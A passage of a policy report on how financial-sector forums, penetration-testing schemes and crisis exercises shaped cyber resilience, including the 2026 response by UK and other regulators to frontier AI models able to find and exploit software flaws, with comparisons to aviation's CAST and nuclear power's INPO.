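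Afterwards the testers interview the security staff to assess how well they detected and handled the attack. They also tell the firm and the regulator what they could have achieved with more time, since real attackers have no 14-week limit. CBEST results in a remediation plan, which the firm drafts and then revises with the regulator, rather than a pass or fail grade. The specialists hold a separate debrief with the regulator about how the process went.

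A test takes nine to twelve months on average, and supervisors then track the repairs for another six to twelve months or longer. The firm must formally confirm when the repairs are complete. None of the consultative forums on AI had a comparable step, so members could describe a problem without anyone checking whether they had fixed it.

### The same weaknesses every year

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), the latest annual summary, covers 13 tests. The testers exploited inconsistently configured or unpatched systems, weak or badly stored passwords, accounts with more access than they needed, poorly separated networks and gaps in monitoring. They also deceived staff, including helpdesk staff. The summary records 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Each was a single step in an attack, so the total is not the number of times testers reached a critical system.

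Most of these findings were familiar. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) lists nearly the same faults, and the Bank's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) already described weak corporate networks as "a recurring issue". The faults may recur because firms agree to remediation plans and then fail to carry them out, or because different firms are tested each year and have the same faults, even if those tested earlier repaired theirs. The summaries do not show which explanation is right, because they do not identify the firms, give the number with each fault, or indicate whether any had been tested before.

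The repetition is better evidence that lessons spread slowly from tested firms to the rest. One reason may be that only participating firms received the results before 2023, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The published summaries also set no new requirements, so a firm that has not taken a test can ignore them. More information may not be enough anyway. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* notes that banks already use public databases of known software flaws, yet the testers still found unpatched systems.

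In their 2025 summary, the regulators warn that quick fixes often leave the underlying cause in place, and they ask firms to check that repairs work in practice. They have seen the remediation plans, so their warning deserves some weight. They could show outsiders whether repairs last by publishing how many of the faults from a firm's previous test reappeared in its next one, without naming the firm.

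### Tested and volunteered evidence

When CBEST began, an official said in ITPro's *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework* that the results should provide "a direct readout on a firm's capability" to withstand attacks. Discussion is less direct. For example, members of the UK's AI forum described weaknesses at unnamed firms. A CBEST finding concerns a particular firm and a system it depends on, so a supervisor knows what needs repair and who has to do it.

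CBEST also includes some volunteered evidence, which can be hard to interpret. Each firm scores its own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers. In 2025 the scores exceeded their targets in every area, and most firms rated their day-to-day intelligence operations as their strongest area, although operations had been among the weakest a year earlier. The whole industry is unlikely to have improved that much in a year. More likely, different firms took part or firms scored themselves more generously. The specialists review the scores and can challenge them, but a supervisor who had only the scores could not tell which explanation was right.

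Tests are not fully independent of the firm either. The firm proposes which systems to include, pays the testers, and removes sensitive technical details before the regulator sees the report. The implementation guide describes how a firm might cheat by leaving out vulnerable systems, warning its security team, altering the final report or pressing the testers for a good result. The testers must report any such attempt, but they have a reason not to if they hope the firm will hire them again.

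The regulators have some protection against this. They accredit the testing companies, attend the main workshops, and receive the assessment of the firm's defences without the firm vetting it first. They also want firms to change testers between tests and will question firms that do not. They say this brings a wider range of methods, but a tester that does not expect to be rehired also has less to lose by being frank.

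Thirteen tests are too few to show how common a weakness is across an industry. If one firm in ten has a certain weakness, the chance that 13 randomly chosen firms all lack it is 0.9^13, or about 25%. The regulators also pick firms to suit their supervisory priorities rather than at random. The summaries can therefore show only that a weakness exists at important firms.

Some risks are also easier to learn about by asking than by testing. Members of the AI Consortium could warn that a supplier may soon replace an AI model, whereas a test would show only how well a bank copes with the model it has at the time.

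### What did compulsion add in Europe?

TIBER-EU, the European Union's counterpart to CBEST, is a common framework for threat-led tests of financial firms. A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU* (2024) describes it as focusing heavily on what participants can learn.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests compulsory for some firms, which must take one at least every three years. A separate regulation sets the criteria for choosing these firms, as A&O Shearman's *European Commission adopts Delegated Regulation on RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025) explains. The European Central Bank (ECB), which is the responsible authority for the largest euro-area banks, has adopted TIBER-EU as the method, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025).

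DORA therefore changed who takes part and how often more than it changed the test itself. One change in method is that testers and defenders must now work through the attack together, which is called purple teaming (Law360, *ECB's TIBER-EU 2.0*, 2025). This should help the defenders understand what they missed.

A UK bank can hardly ignore its own supervisor's request for a CBEST test, so the contrast with the UK is smaller than it looks. Firms can more easily decline STAR-FS, a related UK framework for a wider range of firms. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Implementation Guide* (2024) only encourages firms to consider it.

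A legal duty to test probably has two advantages. Firms with weak defences cannot opt out, which reduces the self-selection that makes voluntary schemes hard to judge. Testing every three years will also let supervisors compare a firm's results with its earlier ones and see whether its repairs lasted. Few banks can have completed two rounds under the new rules yet, because the ECB issued its guide for the largest banks only in November 2025. A firm that tests only because it must may try to keep the scope narrow, which would undo some of the benefit.

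The ECB's 2024 cyber stress test provides the best evidence on how banks respond to this kind of scrutiny. The ECB asked 109 banks to assume that an attack had succeeded and to show how they would recover. Every bank answered a 395-item questionnaire about itself. Supervisors checked 28 of the banks more closely, visiting them and having them demonstrate live that they could restore critical systems from backups. The ECB had promised that the results would not directly affect capital requirements, and it did not publish any bank's results.

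*Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) used confidential ECB data to study what the banks did after the ECB announced the test in March 2023. The paper estimated how much each bank would normally spend on cybersecurity, given its finances and risks, and called the half that spent least relative to this estimate "laggards". After the announcement, the laggards' spending rose by 81% relative to the other banks'. The effect came almost entirely from the quarter of banks furthest below their estimates.

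Part of this rise may have been a rebound. The estimate adjusts for each bank's average spending between 2019 and 2021, so a bank could count as a laggard because its spending had dipped in 2020 and 2021. Spending tends to recover after a temporary dip anyway. There was no sign that the two groups were following different trends before the announcement, but the data covered only three earlier years.

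The researchers conclude that close supervision drove the increase. Among banks that received the most supervisory attention, laggards raised their spending by about 90% relative to the others. Among the remaining banks the figure was about 21%, which could be due to chance. But this contrast depends on how they measured attention. When they grouped banks only by the severity of the supervisors' findings, the two estimates were about 96% and 80%, although the second was very imprecise. The prospect of an inspection may therefore have mattered about as much as what the inspectors found.

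The study also measures harm, which is rare in this field. The number of significant attacks reported by laggards fell by about half relative to the other banks. Their defences may have improved, but Abidi and colleagues acknowledge that banks may also have changed what they reported. A simpler comparison of successful attacks showed no clear difference between the groups. The evidence on attacks is promising but weaker than the evidence on spending. It comes from an exercise in which most banks answered questions about themselves, and the possibility of a check may have made them take those questions more seriously.

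### What banks learned by rehearsing a crisis

ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response* describes Waking Shark II, an early British sector-wide exercise in which 220 people from 20 institutions responded to an imagined cyberattack in 2013. The organisers did not intend to scrutinise individual firms. They concluded that the firms needed to communicate better and that one organisation should lead the industry's public communications in a crisis.

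The later SIMEX exercises are larger. The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019) gives the fullest public account of one, held on 9 November 2018. Staff from 29 major firms joined conference calls to respond to a simulated cyberattack that worsened and disrupted markets for several days. They then explained in writing how they would cope if one of the world's most important banks could not operate for a long time.

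The exercise showed that firms would make very different decisions about when to suspend a service if they could no longer trust their systems. Even if each firm knew its own plan and hid nothing, the conflict became visible only when they all had to respond to the same events. A bank that prudently stops sending payments can leave other banks that were counting on them short of money. The firms also found that they stored data so differently that they would struggle to take over a paralysed bank's services.

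Some evidence suggests that firms acted on these lessons. According to the 2018 report, they had made the improvements to public communication recommended after the 2016 exercise and could now agree on a joint statement in under an hour. This is a specific change in practice, but the organisers were reporting on their own programme and observed the change in another simulation. Plans after 2018 included industry guidelines on suspending services and a playbook for providing a stricken bank's services through other channels.

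Those plans are difficult to follow any further. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 22* (2022) reports that 50 regulated firms took part in a two-day exercise. The Bank's *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes that year's scenario, an infrastructure failure that forced the whole sector to shut down and restart. The 2024 announcement contains no findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether firms still disagreed about when to suspend services. Neither it nor the 2018 report gives an example of a real disruption in which firms used what they had practised.

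Another limit is that participants help design the exercises and can steer them away from the failures they are least ready for. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a partnership between the authorities and industry, developed the 2024 exercise. A total shutdown was not an easy scenario, but the 2018 report drew on the views of participants and organisers and left each firm to deal with its own shortcomings.

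The Bank of England's cyber stress tests, in which firms model a disruption and discuss their response, have had a clearer effect on official policy. In 2022 the Bank asked providers and users of a retail payments scheme to model an incident that corrupted payment data. Its Financial Policy Committee used the test to revise its impact tolerance for payments, the limit it sets on acceptable disruption, according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. Participation is voluntary, so the results may not represent firms that decline.

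The latest stress test began in April 2026 and concerns the failure of a cloud provider, a risk that members of the AI Consortium had also discussed. The Bank has aligned it with that year's SIMEX exercise and plans to publish findings in summer 2027. The Bank also intends to include unregulated institutions in its stress tests, but only as observers and advisers. If a cloud company attends on those terms, it will not have to show how quickly it could restore its services, even though banks will have to show how they would cope without them.

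## How did financial forums respond to frontier AI models in 2026?

The forums described so far mostly dealt with risks that had built up over years, but in April 2026 they faced a sudden one. The AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it from the general public. Fifteen days later, a forum co-chaired by the Bank of England declared that the UK financial sector was prepared. By September, firms were telling the FCA that AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws beyond their ability to respond.

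### Why a model that finds flaws worried banks

Every large bank runs on software with undiscovered flaws. Attackers and defenders search for the same flaws, so a tool that finds them faster helps whichever side acts on the results first. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, including JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

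Earlier models could also find flaws, but Mythos Preview was much better at turning a flaw into a working attack. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reports a test on 898 known flaws in which Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, also ran simulated attacks on company networks. In ten attempts at each, Mythos Preview completed one simulation six times and another three times. No earlier model had completed either.

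The simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, so the results do not show that the model could break into a well-defended bank. But the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a danger that exists even without a successful attack: AI could find flaws faster than banks can safely repair them. Someone has to check each flaw, judge how serious it is, work out which systems it affects, repair it, test the repair and install it. Suppose a bank can safely repair 100 flaws a week and 80 come in. If AI raises the number to 150, a backlog grows by 50 a week. The bank could go faster by testing less, but a badly tested repair can itself bring down a payment system.

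The number of flaws being found was already rising sharply in the spring. The security company Palo Alto Networks normally announced fewer than five vulnerabilities in its products each month, but in May it announced 26, most of them found by AI models. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual rate. By 22 May, Anthropic had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them, or about 7%, to the software's maintainers.

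Banks also share much of their software and many suppliers, so one flaw can expose several banks at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered three scenarios in July. In the best one, defenders stay ahead of attackers and the backlog remains stable. In the second, large firms adapt, but disruption spreads through smaller suppliers and other shared services. In the worst, attackers gain access to powerful models quickly, firms adapt too slowly and the backlog rises sharply. The Committee expected that in all three, firms would have to patch much faster and would make more errors as a result.

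### Who sits on the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group?

The UK could begin its response through an existing forum, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which brought together the main firms and authorities and had developed the Bank's 2024 crisis exercise. Its co-chairs are the Bank's executive director for supervisory risk and the managing director of resilience at UK Finance, the industry trade body. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the group aims to include at least four wholesale banks, four retail banks, four providers of market infrastructure and two insurers. Many members are chief risk officers or chief operating officers, who can change how their firms work. The Bank, the Treasury, the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cybersecurity, also take part.

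CMORG relies on voluntary cooperation, so it can write guidance but cannot require firms to follow it. Its official members do include supervisors, which could press a firm separately. Crisanto and colleagues describe a membership with no seats reserved for AI developers, whose models created the problem, or for consumer groups.

The group also had an AI Taskforce. UK Finance says the Taskforce was created in 2024, when two existing groups, one for chief information officers and one for cybersecurity, became concerned about the rapid adoption of generative AI. Its first priority was to review existing guidance and combine it into a view of good practice for finance. It later published CMORG's guidance on frontier AI. When Mythos appeared, the sector therefore already had people who knew the subject and knew each other.

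### Eight weeks from announcement to guidance

Regulators and policymakers repeatedly warned about Mythos at the International Monetary Fund's spring meeting in mid-April. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world ...", as Insurance Journal reported on 17 April.

CMORG met on 22 April, and its co-chairs issued a much calmer statement describing the industry as "prepared for these developments and emerging cyber risks more broadly", James of Reuters reported. They added that firms would have to keep working on effective practices, such as using AI in their defences and finding ways to automate their response. They also referred firms to recent guidance from FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing centre, which had evidently produced practical advice sooner.

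The statement covered other emerging models as well as Mythos. OpenAI released one of them, GPT-5.5, to the general public the next day. In AISI's evaluation, published on 30 April, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6%. OpenAI had added safeguards against misuse, but Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos no longer kept this level of ability within a small group of organisations.

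In May, CMORG held a wider meeting with firms, the authorities, the NCSC and AISI, and ran a webinar for regulated firms on 14 May. The next day the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement. In the FCA version, they warned that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at greater speed and lower cost. The authorities wanted boards to understand the risk, and firms to repair flaws faster, manage their suppliers, limit access to their systems and recover quickly from disruption. They said in a closing note that they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

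CMORG published its guidance, which the NCSC helped to develop, in early June. According to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026), CMORG warned that the threat could require firms to shorten repairs from weeks to days, and in some cases hours, but did not set this as a deadline. CMORG expects to revise the guidance as the technology changes.

Much of the advice concerns decisions that firms should make before an emergency. FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) lists the recommended controls, which include agreeing how to approve urgent repairs and deciding how much loss of service to accept for a quick repair. A bank that leaves these decisions until a serious flaw appears may spend hours finding someone with the authority to take a payment service offline. CMORG also recommends that firms check their defences continuously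 rather than periodically, and plan for repairing connected systems together.

CMORG moved quickly compared with the earlier AI forum, which took 16 months to produce its final report. But its task was easier, because FIN describes the guidance as consolidating existing commentary from industry and public authorities, and most of the controls were already established practice. The guidance also let each firm set its own repair targets, so two firms could follow it and still repair the same flaw at very different speeds.

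### Was the April statement premature?

The co-chairs may have meant that firms had recovery plans and a way to coordinate, not that their software was free of serious flaws. If so, later events do not contradict them. In a letter to Parliament on 9 July, Bailey (2026) wrote that the Bank's approach to resilience already assumes that disruption will happen. He added that organisations so far seemed to have used the new models mainly for defence. The authorities' decision to rely on existing rules also fits the view that the basic framework was sound.

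However, the co-chairs described the whole industry as prepared, and published accounts of their statement cite no test or survey. Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) says the institutions reached this conclusion after a meeting about the model. Firms can show at a meeting that they know about a problem, but a meeting can't establish how many repairs they can safely make in a week.

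The evidence available in April gave reasons for doubt. The Bank's own CBEST tests had repeatedly found unpatched systems and poorly protected passwords at large financial firms. Crisanto and colleagues also cite figures from Verizon, the telecommunications company, showing that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities on the US cybersecurity agency's list in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The figures are not specific to banks, but they suggest many organisations were falling behind on repairs before Mythos existed.

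The statement's claim that the industry was already prepared also fits poorly with what followed. Six weeks later, CMORG was advising firms that they might have to make repairs in days instead of weeks. In July the Bank began to consider whether firms' present standard of recovery was still adequate. Its two examples of a higher standard, both expensive, were rebuilding systems from scratch in an isolated environment and keeping a stand-in facility that could deliver a minimum level of service.

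In their statement, the co-chairs most likely made a broad claim before anyone had the evidence to support it. They could have said instead that firms had begun to assess the risk. It is harder to show that they meant mainly to reassure. A central bank has good reason to avoid alarming depositors, and a trade body to present its members as competent. But Bailey had spoken in alarming terms only days earlier, and the co-chairs did say that firms had more work to do.

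The April statement legitimised existing practice by making it look safe without changing it. This effect was probably short-lived, since the authorities and CMORG itself soon urged firms to change. A board could still have cited the statement to justify delaying spending on repairs, although no published account describes this happening.

### Who supplied the new information?

Most of the new facts about the models came from outside the forums. In its July report, the Bank relied on AISI's tests, Anthropic's and software companies' counts of flaws, advice from the NCSC and a study by METR, an independent evaluator. It mentioned CMORG as a way of reaching firms rather than as a source of evidence. UK Finance (2026), whose official co-chairs CMORG, summarised the report and also took its facts from AISI and the companies, listing CMORG's meetings and guidance under collective action.

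CMORG could still help by passing this information on. AISI and the NCSC attended the May meeting, so members could hear directly from people who had tested the models or studied the threat. Bailey also wrote that the Bank uses industry forums, alongside its ordinary supervision, to assess how prepared firms are. Much of what the Bank learns about individual firms is confidential, so members may have disclosed weaknesses that are not public.

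The FCA's review, which GRIP's *UK regulator’s multi-firm review* (2026) dates to 2 September, gave outsiders the most information about firms' ability to repair flaws. The FCA had asked firms how they were using, testing and preparing for frontier AI. Firms reported that the main obstacle was their own organisation rather than the models. AI could produce large numbers of findings that were technically possible but hard to confirm or rank. Even after experts discarded many of these, the genuine flaws put considerable pressure on the staff who had to repair and test systems.

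Firms also told the FCA that their usual way of ranking flaws was becoming less reliable. Banks normally fix flaws rated severe before those rated minor, but a model can combine several minor flaws into a route to an important system. Some firms were therefore giving more weight to the damage a whole route could cause than to each flaw's rating.

Firms could learn much of this only by using the models on their own systems, which helps explain why the co-chairs did not know it in April. The review is limited as evidence because the FCA relied on what firms told it and did not publish the number of firms, the size of their backlogs or how long repairs took. The firms' account is more credible because it is unflattering, but a firm that says it is overwhelmed may also want more time from its supervisor.

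A newer forum, the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, has also supplied some practical information. The Bank of England launched it in July for systemically important banks and market infrastructure providers. According to the Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026), members share their experience of using frontier AI in cyber defence, and the forum publishes its main findings. One article, *Frontier AI*, covers the design of a "harness" (the tools, controls and checks around a model). Firms told the FCA that the value they got from AI depended more on this surrounding system than on which model they used.

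In the spring, developers and government evaluators supplied most of the facts about what the models could do. The forum was a partial exception, because only firms could report what happened when they used the models on their own systems. The FCA got this information by asking firms directly, and the Bank got it by bringing together firms with relevant experience.

The new forum's restricted membership disadvantages smaller firms, which can read its articles but cannot question members about what went wrong. In July the Bank said these firms may find it particularly hard to adapt because they have fewer cyber specialists and less money. The FCA aimed its review at small and medium-sized firms for a similar reason.

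### What did other countries set up?

Several Asian and Australian authorities also brought firms together in 2026. The table lists each arrangement's purpose separately from the results or documents that Crisanto and colleagues had recorded by September. It also includes Gold Eagle, a US government clearing house for software flaws.

| Place | Arrangement | Announced purpose | Results or documents recorded |
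|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Task Force on AI-Driven Cyber Risks, with public and private experts | Exchange threat intelligence and coordinate defences | A June circular from the monetary authority to banks; a new testing framework in development |
| Japan | Working group of financial institutions, technology firms, government agencies and the central bank | Develop a common understanding of the threat | A joint request from the regulator and central bank for short-term measures |
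| Singapore | Taskforce of the monetary authority and the banks' association | Share uses of AI in defence and develop guidance | None listed |
| Australia | Industry roundtables held by the prudential and conduct regulators | Raise awareness, explore shared risks and support joint action | Published insights in August, with a checklist for boards and executives |
| United States | Gold Eagle clearing house | Coordinate the discovery, checking and repair of flaws | None listed |

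Australia has the clearest output from a forum, because the regulators published what they had learned at the roundtables. In Hong Kong and Japan, the authorities issued the documents themselves. Hong Kong's supervisor told banks in its circular to review their defences on the assumption that AI could enable attacks at machine speed and scale. This instruction may well change what banks do, but it does not show that the task force achieved anything.

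The recorded results include no figures showing faster repairs, fewer successful attacks or smaller losses. The groups were only a few months old in September, too soon to expect reliable figures on losses, though they could have measured repair times sooner.

Germany relied more on inspection. Its financial supervisor, BaFin, created a division to run targeted technology checks on firms, which take far less time than a full review. Inspection and discussion can work together if a forum identifies a common problem and inspectors then check how widespread it is.

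Gold Eagle has a more practical task than the discussion groups. The Trump administration established it by executive order to coordinate work on flaws across critical infrastructure, which includes banking. The order favours cooperation with industry over licensing frontier models. It also gives eligible operators, including banks, wider access to government cybersecurity tools.

A clearing house such as Gold Eagle could reduce some of the extra work that AI creates. If 30 banks use the same program and their AI tools all find the same flaw, the program's supplier may receive 30 reports. Gold Eagle could check the flaw once and help the supplier send one repair to everyone. But the supplier would still have to write the repair, and each bank would have to test and install it. If Gold Eagle collected reports faster than suppliers could repair the flaws, it would add to the backlog.

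The number of reported flaws would be a misleading measure of Gold Eagle's success, just as volume was for Automated Indicator Sharing. A high count could mean that Gold Eagle works well, that software has become worse, or that one company has connected a new scanner. A better measure would be the time from the first report of a serious flaw until most affected operators have installed a fix.

### What the forums could not control

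In June, banks outside the United States discovered another risk, that they could suddenly lose access to a model. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Three days later, a US export control directive led Anthropic to disable both models for foreign users. The US government lifted the restriction on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard. A foreign bank that had begun relying on either model for defence would have lost it for almost three weeks.

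On 24 June, Australia's prudential regulator was already warning of "sovereign access" risk, meaning that one government's decision can cut off a service that firms in another country depend on. Forums could help banks prepare an alternative but could not restore access.

UK authorities could fall back on the Critical Third Parties regime, which lets regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. In April, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under the regime before the end of 2026. On 9 July Bailey wrote that he expected the Treasury to designate suppliers within days. He added that some important suppliers might not qualify, so banks would still have to manage the risk themselves.

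Bailey also raised the issue internationally as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from major economies. At the end of August he warned the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). He had told Parliament almost the same thing in July, so the warning brought a known concern to a more powerful audience. In June the FSB had begun consulting on twelve sound practices for adopting AI, one of which covers cyber risk and includes early lessons from frontier models. The FSB depends on national authorities to put such practices into effect.

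### Did firms or supervisors change what they did?

The Bank's 2027 cyber stress test will include a frontier AI scenario, and the Bank is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Financial authorities also scheduled an exercise for December to practise coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once. In October, CMORG ran an industry-wide simulation of disruption at a global cloud provider.

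These plans are better evidence of changed practice than the April statement or the June guidance, but CMORG does not deserve most of the credit. The Bank had told Parliament on 1 April, six days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that it was working to include AI scenarios in its tests. Mythos probably made the work more urgent and changed its emphasis. In July the Bank wrote that future tests would probably have to give more weight to disruption at many firms at once.

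Formal expectations have changed less. In November the Bank, the PRA and the FCA opened a consultation, running until 26 February 2027, on guidance for managing cyber risk. The proposed guidance explains how existing requirements apply and adds no new rules. The guidance could still matter, because a supervisor can more easily challenge a bank over a clearly written expectation than over a general duty to be resilient. The Bank had planned the consultation before the FCA published its review, so firms' reports of repair problems may influence the final text but did not prompt the proposal.

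Firms changed too, though it is hard to tell why. By July, many were already using AI to strengthen their defences, and some told the FCA they had learned from early trials which repair processes they might have to adapt. They may have been responding to CMORG's advice, pressure from supervisors or what they saw when they used the models. The FCA did not compare firms that had followed the guidance with firms that had not.

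Concern about cyber risk from frontier AI remained high. In research by the Bank of England and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risk over the next two years. The figure doesn't measure how well firms had prepared. The Bank's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability, partly because AI agents and openly available models had continued to improve.

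The Bank could check whether the response improved repairs. CMORG's guidance already advises firms to report their repair results internally. Supervisors could collect those results and, without naming any firm, publish the typical time to repair a serious flaw before and after June 2026 and the number of serious flaws still open after 30 days. They would need both figures because a firm can reduce its average repair time by fixing the easy flaws and leaving the difficult ones.

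## What separates cooperation that cut accidents from cooperation that changed little?

The forums on frontier AI were only months old in late 2026, and the older schemes in finance and cybersecurity seldom measured harm. Other industries have counted their accidents or pollution for decades. In US aviation and nuclear power, safety improved greatly after firms began to work on it together. In the US chemical industry, pollution fell by almost half during a large cooperative programme, but firms outside the programme improved at least as fast as its members.

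### How US airlines decide what to fix

US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997, which killed 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. GAO later estimated that if the rate stayed the same, growing traffic could raise the number of fatal commercial accidents to nine a year by 2007. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to meet the commission's goal. Its members include airlines, manufacturers, NASA, and unions of pilots and air traffic controllers.

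Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST, describes its method in AeroSafety World (2007). CAST first listed the US airline accidents from 1987 to 1996 that had killed someone or destroyed the aircraft. It sorted them by type and began with the three deadliest types: crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground, accidents during approach and landing, and loss of control in flight.

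For each type of crash, an analysis team reconstructed well-documented cases step by step. The first team studied ten flights into the ground, from several countries. It noted everything that people had done wrong or failed to do, including some problems that the original investigators had not mentioned. It then proposed 106 remedies and scored how well each would work. The team on approach and landing proposed another 192.

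A second team dropped the weaker remedies and checked whether the rest were technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, quick enough, achievable without lengthy rulemaking and acceptable to the public. The team reduced nearly 300 ideas to 13 projects, each with a plan that named who would act, by when and at what cost. Member organisations sent senior officials who could commit them to these plans.

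A third team, which is permanent, estimates how much risk each project removes and tracks its adoption. In simplified form, it adds up the following for all the accidents on the list:

*risk removed* = *severity of the accident* × *chance that the project would have prevented it* × *share of the fleet that has adopted it*

Suppose a crash killed everyone on board, which gives it a severity of 1. A new warning device would have had a 60% chance of preventing it, and half the fleet now has the device. The project gets credit for removing 0.3 of that crash. The credit grows only as airlines install the device, so holding more meetings does not raise CAST's score.

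By October 2007 CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects. It expected its plan to cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and to save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. It rejected other proposals that would have cost far more and added little safety.

### What else could explain the 83% fall?

In 2007 CAST estimated that its projects had removed 73% of the risk, using a model that depends on the team's own scores for how well each project works. A more widely quoted figure is the 83% fall in the fatality risk of US commercial aviation between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credited CAST with the whole fall in a document from the US road safety agency, NHTSA (2016), but the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

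Flying was also becoming safer before CAST existed. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has fallen by about 50% per decade for five decades. The worldwide risk fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017, according to ScienceBlog's *Airline safety continues to improve, new MIT study shows*.

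An 83% fall leaves 17% of the original risk, whereas the long-run trend would have left about 50%. The US risk in 2008 was therefore about a third of what the trend alone would predict. This comparison may understate CAST's effect, because China and other countries adopted many of its measures, which would have helped lower the worldwide average. It may also overstate the effect, because CAST began after an unusually bad run of accidents and the next decade would probably have been better anyway.

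Fatal accidents are also too rare to give a precise percentage. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 fatal or aircraft-destroying accidents on US airlines in 23 years, with a combined risk equal to 13.9 full planeloads. That is about 0.6 planeloads a year, so one crash that kills everyone on board can noticeably change a decade's result.

Individual projects provide clearer evidence. US passenger airlines have almost eliminated crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, partly because of devices that warn pilots about terrain. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) promoted these devices, but the FAA also made them compulsory, so both cooperation and regulation contributed.

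Cooperation had a clearer effect on a later problem with the same devices. Pilots were getting used to ignoring the warnings because many seemed false or overcautious. ASIAS, a data-sharing programme whose members account for 99% of US commercial airline operations, found this in voluntary reports and worked out what was setting off the alarms. CAST adopted two measures in response, and reports of nuisance alarms fell. The airlines and the FAA had found a hidden risk, changed practice and measured the result, although a fall in nuisance alarms does not show that crashes also fell.

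### How nuclear plants inspect one another

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the utilities recognised that what one of them did could affect them all, and they gave INPO ample authority to press individual members to change.

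Part of that shared interest was financial. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law requires every reactor owner to contribute. Devanney, a blogger who is harshly critical of the federal regulator, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The industry's mutual insurer has also considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums, so a poor rating can cost a utility money.

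INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other plants, who know where to look for problems. Between visits, INPO collects data on equipment, power output and the number of unplanned events. Its digital platform lets a utility compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry, according to an INPO official in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). If the data or an inspection shows a large enough gap, INPO formally records it as an area for the plant to improve.

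INPO then presents its evaluations to the industry's chief executives. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that attendance is mandatory but the reviews stay private. The head of one utility said he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units but knew less about his coal-fired ones. A plant manager can explain away a critical report more easily than a chief executive can ignore a poor rating that competitors have just seen.

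The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), inspects plants itself and can close them. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO could therefore keep most of its findings private while its members knew it might pass some to the NRC.

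INPO told the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical nuclear plant shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, and that by 2010 the typical number was zero. These shutdowns are a measure of near misses, because each one means that something went wrong and the safety system worked as intended.

No large US reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, but this is weaker evidence that the risk fell than it seems. Only about a tenth of US reactors' operating experience to date came before that accident. Even if the risk had never changed, a single meltdown would have had roughly a one-in-ten chance of falling in that early period.

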